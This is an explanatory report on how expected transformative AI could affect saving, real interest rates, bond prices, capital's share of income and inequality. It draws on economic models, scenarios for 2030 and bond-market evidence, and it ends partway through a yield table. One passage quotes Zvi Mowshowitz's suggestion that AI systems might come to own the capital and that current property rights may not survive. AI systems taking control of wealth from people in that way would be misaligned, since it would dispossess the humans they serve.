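# Saving for transformative AI: capital returns, interest rates and the competition to own future AI

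## The question and the economics needed to follow it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most human work and raise economic growth far above its historical rate. If it arrives, much of the income that now goes to workers could go to whoever owns the AI. People who expect this have a reason to prepare, and economists have begun to model how they would prepare and how that would affect interest rates, share prices and bonds.

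A couple, both thirty-five, earn $100,000 a year between them and had planned to work for another thirty years. They now believe that AI will eliminate their wages within twenty years. After that they would live on what they own, plus whatever the government provides, so they have to decide how much to save and whether to hold shares, government bonds, a house or cash. To draw $50,000 a year without reducing their wealth, they would need about $1.7 million if it earns 3% a year after inflation, $5 million if it earns 1%, or $500,000 if it earns 10%. Those returns depend in turn on how many other households expect the same thing.

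Elon Musk says people don't need to save for a retirement ten or twenty years off, because AI and robots will make goods abundant for everyone (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Some people in Silicon Valley fear the opposite, that AI will create a "permanent underclass". Kantrowitz (2026) describes this fear, and doubts it, in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?* Musk's advice is sound only if the abundance reaches people who own nothing, and the couple worry that it won't.

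Surveys of workers are also mixed. Economists call saving against a possible loss of income precautionary saving, and would expect more of it from people who fear for their jobs. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* reports the reverse for the United States. About 10% of workers surveyed in December 2025 feared losing their own job to AI. Across the 2024 and 2025 surveys, workers with this fear were roughly 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year. Some of them may have been short of money. The survey also treated saving as separate from investing, so a worker who stopped adding to a bank account to buy shares could have counted as saving less. In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi instead measured contributions to voluntary pension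 plans in Luxembourg, and found that workers who saw more risk from technology contributed more.

### What "the return on capital" can mean

Economists divide national income into the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to owners of capital. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses a conventional figure of 0.36 for the capital share, which leaves workers 64 cents of every dollar. The couple fear that the 64 cents will shrink towards nothing. If it does, they will want to own capital, so they will want to know what return it will earn.

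That question is ambiguous because "the return on capital" can mean the rental rate of capital, the real interest rate or the return on shares. Much of the disagreement about AI and interest rates comes from this ambiguity.

The rental rate is what one more unit of productive capital earns in a year, after depreciation. If a $10,000 server brings in $3,000 a year after running costs and loses $2,000 in value, its rental rate is 10%. The real interest rate is the return on lending after inflation, here on a loan thought safe unless stated otherwise. A lender who charges 5% while prices rise by 2% earns about 3% in real terms. For traded loans, such as government bonds, the usual measure is the yield, the yearly return at the bond's current price. Some governments issue bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, and the yield on these measures the real interest rate almost directly.

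Shares are claims on firms' profits, which can be lower than expected. Buyers therefore expect shares to return more than safe bonds, and the difference is called the equity premium. In *The Rate of Return on Everything*, a long-run history quoted by Equitable Growth, Jordà and colleagues found that the average return on risky assets was about 6% to 8% across all eras and was often more stable than the safe rate. When the gap between the two widened in wartime, it was mostly because safe rates collapsed.

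In the simplest textbook model, which has no risk, all of these returns are equal. In practice they diverge for long periods. *The Four R-stars* (Reis, 2025) compares the return on productive capital in the United States with the yield on long-term government bonds between 1995 and 2019. The return on productive capital hardly changed, while the real yield on the bonds fell by between 2 and 3 percentage points. Whether the return on capital fell over this period therefore depends on which return is used.

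The claim that AI will make capital more profitable is about the rental rate of capital, and doesn't imply that government bonds will pay more. Forecasts of transformative AI differ on which of these returns will rise. In some, the safe interest rate rises steeply, and in others it falls while the expected return on shares rises.

### Consumption smoothing and the rule of thumb

The link between growth and interest rates starts from what economists call consumption smoothing: people try to even out their spending over time, because an extra $1,000 matters more to them in a lean year than in a good one. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist, gives the example of someone who will earn far more next year, perhaps after changing jobs. That person has little reason to save this year and may well want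 to borrow.

The Euler equation makes the idea exact. It is the condition that a saver gains nothing by moving one more unit of spending between today and later. If the unit were worth more next year, with interest added, the saver would put more aside, and would go on doing so until the advantage had gone. In words:

value of one more dollar today = (1 + interest rate) × value of one more dollar next year, marked down for impatience

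Turning this into a rule about growth takes one further assumption, about how fast the value of extra spending falls as people grow richer. The standard models describe it with a single number, η (eta), known as risk aversion. With η = 1, someone who spends twice as much gets half as much good out of an extra dollar. With η = 2, that person gets a quarter. If spending grows at a rate g, the value of an extra dollar next year is therefore its value today divided by (1 + g) raised to the power η. Write r for the real interest rate and ρ (rho) for impatience, put these into the condition above, and the result is

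1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η

For small percentages this is very nearly

real interest rate ≈ impatience + η × expected growth

This rule of thumb is also called the Ramsey rule. The British government uses a version of it to weigh the future benefits of public projects against their present costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* describes impatience as society's preference for having benefits now rather than later. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, lists the values in force at the time as 0.5% for impatience, 1 for η and 2% a year for growth. The rule gives 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5%. The Treasury then adds 1 percentage point for the risk that a catastrophe leaves nobody alive to benefit, for a total of 3.5%.

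Market rates are close to the 2.5%. Freeman and Groom give a 30-year real yield of 2.2% for Britain in June 2026, and Halperin, speaking on 31 March 2026, gave 2.75% for the United States. The match doesn't mean much, because η is hard to pin down. Freeman and Groom think a value from 1 to 1.5 is likely for Britain, and at η = 2 the same 2% growth gives a rate of 4.5%. Freeman and Groom warn against taking the rule too literally. This report uses it to show which way expected growth moves rates, and roughly how strongly.

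A single person who expects to be rich can borrow from somebody else, but if everyone expects to be rich, everyone wants to borrow and few want to lend. The interest rate then has to rise until enough people are willing to postpone spending. Halperin also notes that demand for capital can raise interest rates, because firms that borrow heavily to build data centres compete for the same savings.

Three qualifications to the rule come up again and again in arguments about AI.

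Uncertainty about growth lowers the safe rate. People who cannot tell whether the future will be good or terrible save with the terrible case in mind, because that is when an extra dollar would help most. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give the standard correction, which subtracts half of η² times the variance of growth. In ordinary times, with η = 2 and growth that typically strays 2 percentage points from its average, this takes less than a tenth of a point off the rate. If growth typically strayed by 10 points, it would take off 2 points. In Wachter and Wachter's 2026 model of AI investment, expected long-term growth is about 7%, with substantial risk. The safe rate rises by only about half a point and the equity premium by about 3 points, so the expected return on shares rises about seven times as much as the safe rate.

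The rule also depends on *whose* spending will grow. The couple at the start expect to lose their wages rather than get richer along with the economy. Suppose they foresee their spending falling by 2% a year. With the Treasury's values, the rule gives 0.5% − 2% = −1.5%, so they would keep lending even if they got back slightly less than they had lent. This would be true however fast the national economy grew. Much of the dispute over whether rates will rise or fall is about whether people like this couple, or people who own a great deal of AI, set the price of safe bonds.

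Finally, the rule assumes that extra spending is worth less to people as they grow richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* includes an objection from the writer Nicholas Decker that growth brings better goods as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar will buy far better things in twenty years, people may prefer to save it until then, and the extra saving could lower interest rates. This is possible only if the new goods are good enough to outweigh the ordinary effect of already having plenty.

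Central bankers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. The neutral rate is the real interest rate at which monetary policy neither speeds up nor slows the economy. Many estimates of it for the United States have risen by roughly 1 percentage point since 2020, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to push it higher because, as explained above, investment will rise and households that expect better pay will save less. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, and the former governor Stephen Miran hold that AI will cut costs and expand what the economy can produce, so the central bank can keep rates lower for some time without causing inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch read this as implying a lower neutral rate. But Warsh and Miran's argument is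 about inflation, and it leaves out the way households smooth their spending over time, which is the basis of the rule of thumb.

### Why long bonds lose value when rates rise

For the couple, a change in interest rates also alters the value of what they already own. The effect is largest for bonds that pay a long way in the future. Consider a bond that makes a single payment of 1, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. A buyer who wants a yearly return of y will pay

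price = 1 / (1 + y)^30

which is the formula that Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use for bonds of this kind, turned round to give the price. At a yield of 3% the bond costs about 0.41. Now let the yield on new thirty-year bonds rise to 7.21%, the rate that Maresca calculates for one set of forecasts of AI's arrival when only expected growth is at work. Nobody will pay 0.41 for the old bond any longer, because 0.12 is enough to secure the same payment of 1. The price falls to about 0.12, and the holder has lost about 70%.

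The loss is so large because the higher rate compounds over thirty years. The same rate change lowers the price of a one-year bond from 0.97 to 0.93, or about 4%. The thirty-year bond still pays 1 at maturity, so a holder who can wait loses only the chance to lend at 7.21%. A couple who need the money when their wages stop may not be able to wait.

Bondholders gain by the same arithmetic when rates fall. If the thirty-year yield fell from 3% to 1%, the price would rise from 0.41 to 0.74, a gain of 80%. Reis notes that holders of ten-year American government bonds repeatedly made such gains as yields declined before the pandemic. A long bond is therefore close to a pure bet on the direction of safe interest rates. For shares, higher rates reduce what buyers will pay today for a given future profit, but the growth that raised the rates may also raise profits, and Chow and colleagues conclude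 that share prices could rise or fall.

### Where economists disagree

Chow and colleagues argue that the prospect of transformative AI raises real interest rates whether people expect it to enrich them or to kill them, since either way they have less reason to save. Maresca's 2025 paper adds that people would compete to own capital before AI arrives, to secure a share of what AI later earns, and that this would raise interest rates much further. In a later Maresca paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero while growth jumps from 2% to 11%. Maresca writes that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", as quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, but a range this wide is of limited help to a couple choosing between bonds and shares. Other economists doubt the premise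 that the labour share will collapse. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI never becomes transformative, because production still needs human thought and human thought stays scarce. In that scenario, AI's share of income rises at first and then falls back, and the couple keep their wages.

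## Whether automation lowers labour's share and raises the return on capital

The couple plan to save because they believe that AI will shrink workers' share of national income and that the capital they buy beforehand will earn a good return. These are separate beliefs, because owners as a group can collect a larger share of national income while each dollar of capital earns less than it used to.

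### How easily machines replace workers

If an economy keeps adding machines while the number of workers stays the same, each new machine is a little less useful than the last, because fewer workers are free to use it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) gives the example of a third hammer, which adds less than the first two when people have only two hands.

How quickly the usefulness falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms shift towards machines. At σ = 0.5 they end up with roughly 5% more machines per worker, and at σ = 2 with roughly 20% more. In a production function where σ is constant, income divides between owners and workers like this:

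capital share ÷ labour share = constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose the capital share is initially 40%, so the ratio on the left is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then doubles. At σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio halves to 0.33 and the capital share falls to 25%. At σ = 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio rises by a factor of 1.41 to 0.94 and the capital share rises to about 49%. At σ = 1, the exponent is zero and the shares do not change.

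The return on capital follows a different formula:

return = capital share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from an economy in which capital is worth about three and a half years of output and loses 5% of its value a year. Each dollar of capital therefore corresponds to about 29 cents of annual output. Capital owners receive 40% of that, or 11.5 cents, and keep 6.5 cents after depreciation. Doubling capital while holding the workforce and technology fixed gives the results below.

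| | Before | After, σ = 0.5 | After, σ = 1 | After, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 40% | 25% | 40% | 49% |
| Output | 100 | 125 | 132 | 136 |
| Output per dollar of capital | $0.29 | $0.18 | $0.19 | $0.20 |
| Return after depreciation | 6.5% | −0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| Wage | 100 | 156 | 132 | 117 |

In the last column, capital owners collect nearly half of national income, yet the return on capital has fallen by 2 percentage points because they have twice as much capital but only about 65% more income from it, before depreciation. Wages rise in every column, and most where machines are worst at replacing people.

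So piling up capital doesn't raise the return on it, whatever σ is. The return rises only if technology changes so that firms want more capital than they already have. Automation can do this, because it lets capital do work that only people could do before.

### When machines can build machines

The return falls in the table because there are too few workers for the added capital. A robot that can do a worker's job doesn't need a worker to operate it. If robots can also build robots and produce the materials and energy that go into them, doubling the stock of machines doubles everything production needs, so output doubles too.

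Output per dollar of capital then stops falling and settles at a constant, which economists write as A. The capital share goes to 100%, and the return becomes A minus depreciation. Korinek uses this expression for the neutral rate in a machine economy, in slides on the Bank of England's website. If a dollar of robots produces 30 cents a year and loses 10 cents in value, the return is 20%, and it stays at 20% even after the stock of robots has grown a hundredfold. If owners reinvested all of it, the economy would grow 20% a year.

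This explains why the return would stop falling, but it could stop at a high or low level. If the economy in the table kept adding capital at σ = 2, the return before depreciation would fall towards 4.6%, less than the 5% that the machines lose each year. Machines of today's quality can replace workers in that economy, but so expensively that nobody would build enough of them. A high return requires machines that can replace workers and are cheap for what they produce.

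In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review growth models and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share, even if people still did the research. They are less sure about wages, which could rise or fall because workers would receive a small share of an enormous output.

### Piketty's argument, moved to the future

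In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates over generations because rich families save more and earn higher returns, though a war or a spendthrift heir can interrupt the process. This concentration can keep widening the income gap only if capital's share of income does not fall as capital accumulates. Piketty's argument required σ to be above 1, and he believed it had been for centuries.

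Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about that. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also point out that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which would be strange if machines could already replace it. And if σ had been above 1, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace.

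Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarce relative to output and its share of income dipped, whereas with σ below 1 it should have risen. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and that the anomaly disappears in a 2014 analysis by Matthew Rognlie, which excluded housing and allowed for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods. The case against Piketty's reading of this period looks strong. In the past, accumulating capital lowered the return on all capital and raised wages, which limited the inequality that saving could cause.

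Full automation would remove that limit. Trammell and Patel expect the distribution of income to become more like that of capital, which is far more unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American inequality is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Shares in public companies are even more concentrated, with the richest 1% of households owning 54% of them and the poorest half owning 1%. People with little wealth hold much of it in their homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that an ordinary house would gain from automation, since it doesn't help produce robots or energy.

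After that, small differences in saving would compound. If two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests everything it earns while the other reinvests half, the first will be about twice as rich as the second after thirty years at a 5% return, and nearly fourteen times as rich at 20%. Nobody could catch up by working. The richest could also invest in fast-growing private companies that aren't open to ordinary savers. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep and progressive tax on capital, agreed among countries, could keep inequality from becoming extreme.

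The argument assumes that people will keep owning the capital. In *Dos Capital*, a round-up of replies to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from the premises but finds the premises odd. If AI systems can hold property and invest better than people, they may end up with the capital, and current property rights may not survive such a change. Either outcome would undermine the couple's plan to live on what they own.

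### How far capital's share could rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labour and that capital's share will rise. He objects to the inference that the share will therefore reach 100%. Capital's share could go from 30% to 70% and stay there, and workers would still receive 30% of a much larger income.

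He argues that the labour share can vanish only if machines either replace people perfectly in every task or accumulate without end. Savers will keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its depreciation and reward them for waiting. Suppose savers in the σ = 2 economy above require a 3% return after depreciation of 5%. They stop adding machines when the return before depreciation falls to 8%. At that point the economy has about four times its original capital and a capital share of 57.5%, well short of 100%.

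Albrecht adds that AI will raise the return that new capital has to earn, because the fast progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return on top, each new machine has to earn 33% a year. For capital to grow without limit, new machines have to keep earning that much however large the capital stock becomes.

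Obsolescence is a real cost to an investor, but it seems weaker as a limit on how much capital the economy ends up with. Suppose a $10,000 server loses $3,000 of its value because a new one that does the same work costs only $7,000. The next saver then gets the same work for 30% less. Albrecht raises the return that capital must earn to cover obsolescence, but holds fixed what a dollar of machinery can produce, even though the same progress raises that too. His more general point still holds. Returns will start to fall again if land, energy or anything else that machines can't make runs short. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at only about 5% of world income today, and think it may be a long time before they matter much more.

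Albrecht also objects to the tax on capital. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they respond to the tax by building less capital until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate. Firms then pay more for capital, and workers have less of it to work with. In the economy above, if savers insist on 6.5%, a 20% tax on the return raises the return before tax to about 8.1% and lowers wages by about 8%. The easier it is for machines to replace people, the more the capital stock shrinks. International agreement doesn't solve this, because savers can still avoid the tax by spending their money.

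That is a good reason for caution during a transition in which most people live on wages. It is a much weaker reason in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where wages are a negligible part of income and people without capital need transfers. Mowshowitz similarly argues that output would be so large that even a small tax would pay for a great deal. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth but still favour it. In a later addition to the essay, they note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid the harm to saving, though wealth would continue to concentrate.

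The other way for labour to keep a large share is for some work to stay human. People may always prefer a human carer, or want to watch human athletes. Labour's share then depends on how people change their spending when everything else gets cheap. Suppose they spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on human services, and then the goods fall to a tenth of their price. Human services grow to 76% of spending if people find the two hard to substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but shrink to 9% if the elasticity is 2.

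Trammell and Patel say this means that full automation doesn't require a machine for every job. It is enough that each human service has a machine-made alternative which people accept, so that they don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Patel, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that sports and restaurants could hold back an economy that is building structures around the sun to collect its energy. He is probably right that they wouldn't prevent the building, but income shares depend on spending, and people with very cheap energy might still spend most of their money in restaurants with human waiters. Investment is also part of national income, however, so the restaurants' share would stay small if the owners of machines put nearly everything they earn into more machines.

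If human work stays scarce, that would be good for the couple's wages but less good for their savings. In Korinek's slides, the price of machine-made goods falls steadily while the "human touch" remains the bottleneck. An investor in such an economy could own more machines each year, while the machines' products buy fewer hours of human care each year.

### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, model how AI could change labour's and capital's shares of income and the return on capital by the start of 2030. In their model, production consists of many tasks, each done by a worker or by capital, whichever is cheaper. AI can make a worker more productive at a task or take it over completely. Here σ measures substitution between tasks rather than between capital and labour as a whole, and they set it at 0.5. They assume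 that AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and that people who lose such work take time to find other jobs.

The three scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

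| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | – | +3% | +19% | +81% |
| Return after depreciation | 6.5% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

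The labour share falls in all the scenarios even though σ is below 1. In the earlier example, a low σ protected workers as capital accumulated. Here AI moves tasks from workers to capital, along with the pay for those tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI fully takes over tasks that earn 27% of labour income. This alone would cut the labour share from 60% to about 44%. But AI does these tasks at less than half the cost, and because tasks don't easily replace one another, firms spend a smaller share of their money on them and a larger share on the tasks people still do. This raises the labour share to 49%. Capital then becomes scarce and more expensive, which lowers the labour share to 45%.

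In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but total pay is almost exactly the same because workers get a much smaller share. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Wages for cognitive workers, such as accountants, are 11.5% lower than without AI, and 17.9% of these workers are unemployed. Wages in all other occupations, including electrical work, are about a third higher, so the couple's prospects depend a good deal on what work they do.

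Owners' income is 81% higher, but the return has risen by less than 2 percentage points, because most of the extra income comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. The size of the rise in the return depends on the assumption that each 1% increase in the rental rate, before depreciation, increases the supply of capital by 3%. Korinek and colleagues say that nobody has measured this number for their purpose, so they also try other values. If a 1% increase in the rental rate increases the supply by only 1%, the return in the extreme scenario reaches 10.3% and the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI. If unlimited capital is available at the old return, the return stays at 6.5% and the average wage is 30% higher. The labour share falls in every case, to between 41% and 49%.

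In this model, automation raises capital's share across the range of assumptions, but it raises the return only to the extent that the economy is slow to build more capital. Owning capital gives workers who save some insurance, because the return is highest in the cases where wages do worst.

These estimates of returns may still be too low. Korinek and colleagues make the supply of capital depend only on the rental rate and leave out the Euler equation. They say that adding it could raise the return substantially. They also stop at 2030 because they leave out advances in robotics, so their model doesn't cover the economy of self-building machines.

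### What has happened to the labour share so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the American labour share at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is the best-known measure of the share, and it divides workers' pay and benefits by the value of output in all businesses outside farming. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information.

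Other measures give different levels. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) measures pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, and reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Gross income includes depreciation, the money owners need just to keep their capital intact. The Tax Foundation instead uses net income and puts labour's share at 68.3%, well below its peak of 75% in the 1970s but close to its level of about 69% in the late 1940s.

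One reason the labour share is harder to measure than it looks, according to the economist Jared Bernstein in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, is that self-employment income mixes wages and profit. Nobody can say exactly how much of a self-employed plumber's income is which. The Tax Foundation puts such income, about 9% of the total, in a separate category. None of these levels of the labour share should be compared directly with the 60% in Korinek and colleagues' model, but the changes over time are more informative.

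Much of the fall in labour's share came before AI could have caused it. Haver Analytics, which removes certain taxes from the measure, finds that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and says that a further fall driven by AI "hasn't happened yet". The Tax Foundation finds that capital's share of net income had its largest recent rise in 2020 and 2021, before companies released today's AI tools. GDN Online reports that the usual explanations for the long decline in labour's share are weaker unions and the movement of well-paid jobs abroad.

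The decline in labour's share since the pandemic looks much like earlier ones. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026), a New York Fed study, found that the share moved with the business cycle in a similar way and that reallocation made a similar contribution. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, judges AI's effects on the labour market to be small and mixed so far, with some sign of an effect on people early in their careers. It also judges that the recent improvement in productivity mostly reflects older causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, agrees about productivity, crediting a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

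This evidence is stronger for the years up to 2025 than for the past few months. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labour's share has fallen by a full percentage point since the first quarter of that year, when it was 53.7%. AI could explain some of that fall, but its size doesn't identify the cause. The Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that labour's share fell by 1.6% over the year to the third quarter, which is a little under one percentage point. That is close to the average yearly pace in the substantial scenario, where the share loses four points in four years, but the United States has also seen similar declines without AI. Growth is a better way to distinguish the substantial scenario from an ordinary decline, since the scenario has the economy growing by 5.4% a year by 2030. US nonfarm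 business output grew by 2.6% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau.

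## The view that expected growth or extinction raises interest rates

Long-term interest rates depend on what people expect, unlike figures for growth and the labour share, which show what AI has already done to the economy. Anyone making a thirty-year loan has to consider what the world will be like when the borrower repays it. In an essay posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI within thirty years, rates would already be far higher than they were. They turned the essay into a paper and were still revising it in June 2026.

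Halperin and his coauthors considered an extreme version of transformative AI, which either does what people want and raises world growth to at least 30% a year, or does something else and kills everyone. Halperin says they took this scenario from people in San Francisco who were moving tens of billions of dollars based on it, and wanted to check it against market prices. In the podcast interview *Basil Halperin*, Benzell and Fradkin asked which price to look at, and he complained that there was no liquid long-term market for betting directly on AI's arrival. He uses interest rates instead because expecting either outcome should raise them.

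### Why either outcome would raise rates

By the rule of thumb, with impatience of 1% and η = 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With η = 2, the same increase in growth would raise the rate from 5% to 61%. The real rates that Chow and colleagues collected for their essay never went above 5%.

Extinction works through the lender's chance of being alive to collect. Suppose humanity has a probability p of dying out each year. The Euler equation becomes

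value of one more dollar today = (1 + interest rate) × (1 − p) × value of one more dollar next year if alive, marked down for impatience

and for small percentages the rule of thumb becomes

real interest rate ≈ impatience + p + η × expected growth

A yearly extinction risk of 1% therefore adds about 1 percentage point to the rate, whatever η is, while an extra point of growth adds η points. The British Treasury's extra percentage point for catastrophe is the same term. At η = 2, a point of growth raises the rate as much as two points of extinction risk. Andrews and Farboodi use this equivalence to translate the average movement in bond yields around AI releases into either 0.049 points of annual growth or 0.098 points of yearly extinction risk. They also point out that total abundance would affect rates as extinction does, because people who already had everything they wanted would have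 no use for a repaid dollar.

Extinction risk can raise interest rates even if people keep saving for the future. A household that sees a 2% chance of extinction each year still saves for the 98% chance of survival, but it needs a slightly higher return to save as much as before.

Most of the evidence that people behave this way concerns individuals' own life expectancy. After a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about sixty, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on threats to whole populations is poor. Chow and colleagues write in their essay that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but their November 2023 draft describes much the same research as mostly finding that they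 saved more. Either way, this research is a weak guide to extinction, because a nuclear war would leave survivors who would benefit from any savings.

### Evidence from 89 countries

Many economists doubt that growth and interest rates move together. Andrews and Farboodi list five papers from 2013 to 2024 that found a modest or negative relationship.

Chow and colleagues think that earlier researchers measured real rates badly. Most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so researchers have to subtract the inflation that lenders expected, which they usually estimate by projecting past inflation forward. In September 2023 this method would have predicted US inflation of 3.7% over the coming year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the estimated real rate would have been one percentage point too low. Short-term rates are also a problem because central banks control them. A central bank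 that raises rates to fight inflation slows the economy, so high rates can accompany low growth for a year or two, even if high expected growth raises rates over ten or twenty years.

The draft therefore uses ten-year rates and measures them in two ways. For 14 countries it uses inflation-linked bonds, which need no estimate of inflation. For a wider group it takes the yield on ordinary government bonds and subtracts professional economists' ten-year inflation forecasts. These forecasts come from Consensus Economics surveys, which cover 89 countries over about thirty years and also supply growth forecasts. Chow and colleagues also subtract an estimate of government default risk, based on what investors pay to insure against default.

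They then compare changes in the real rate with changes in expected growth. The numbers below show how many percentage points the rate rose, on average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point.

| Change measured | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
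| Over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All twelve are positive, and the average is 0.53. This number is η in the rule of thumb, so the effect in the data appears weaker than in the essay's example, where η = 1. Taken literally, a jump from 2% to 30% growth would raise the rate by about 15 points instead of 28, which would still be unmistakable.

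Chow and colleagues are extrapolating from small changes in expected growth to a change of 28 percentage points, though. To reduce noise, they dropped cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, but they report that the signs of the estimates stay the same with those cases included. Changes in expected growth also explain at most 10% of the variation in rate changes, so rates move mostly for other reasons in ordinary times. The draft doesn't establish that growth expectations cause the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues planned to test this with patent announcements but had not finished that part. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version finds that real rates correlate with both the growth that forecasters expected and the growth that later occurred.

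A longer history fits the theory less well. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, find that long-term real rates in advanced economies have drifted down since the Renaissance. Growth sped up over that time, so the rule of thumb alone predicts the opposite. Responding to earlier estimates of this kind, Chow and colleagues argue that old government bonds were risky and that lenders accepted lower rates as governments became more reliable. They also cite research suggesting that people have become more patient. Both explanations are plausible, but together they must more than offset the effect of growth. At η = 1, a rise in growth from almost zero to 2% a year should have added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate.

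### Long timelines or mistaken investors

The American thirty-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. The 2023 essay concludes that either investors are right and transformative AI is unlikely for the next thirty to fifty years, or they are badly wrong and rates are too low. In the second case, anyone who knows better could profit by betting that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues think it reasonable to start by trusting the investors, because financial markets are usually good at combining what many people know.

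Real rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center interview of March 2026, Halperin described the thirty-year rate of 2.75% as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks the rise since the pandemic probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch also find that AI news doesn't account for the rise in the neutral rate. Halperin thinks the current level rules out only the most extreme growth in the near term. He says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth or the present 2% to 3%, and he finds a boom like the late 1990s quite plausible.

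Borrowing by AI companies, such as the Meta bond issue of about $27 billion that Halperin mentions, can push up interest rates even if no household expects to become rich. High rates would therefore be weaker evidence for transformative AI than low rates are against it.

How much low rates rule out depends on how soon AI is supposed to arrive and how confident investors are that it will. The essay's jump from 3% to 31% assumes certainty, whereas the table below assumes investors see only some chance of an acceleration. With the Treasury's values, which include η = 1, the yield is 2.5% if nothing unusual happens. In the accelerated future, growth is 30% a year for the last ten years of a thirty-year bond's life, or the last five of a ten-year bond's. The bond's price today is the probability-weighted average of what its payment would be worth in each future. The table shows the resulting yields,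 along with those from the same calculation for extinction before the bond pays.

| Chance of the event | 30-year yield, growth | 30-year yield, extinction | 10-year yield, growth | 10-year yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
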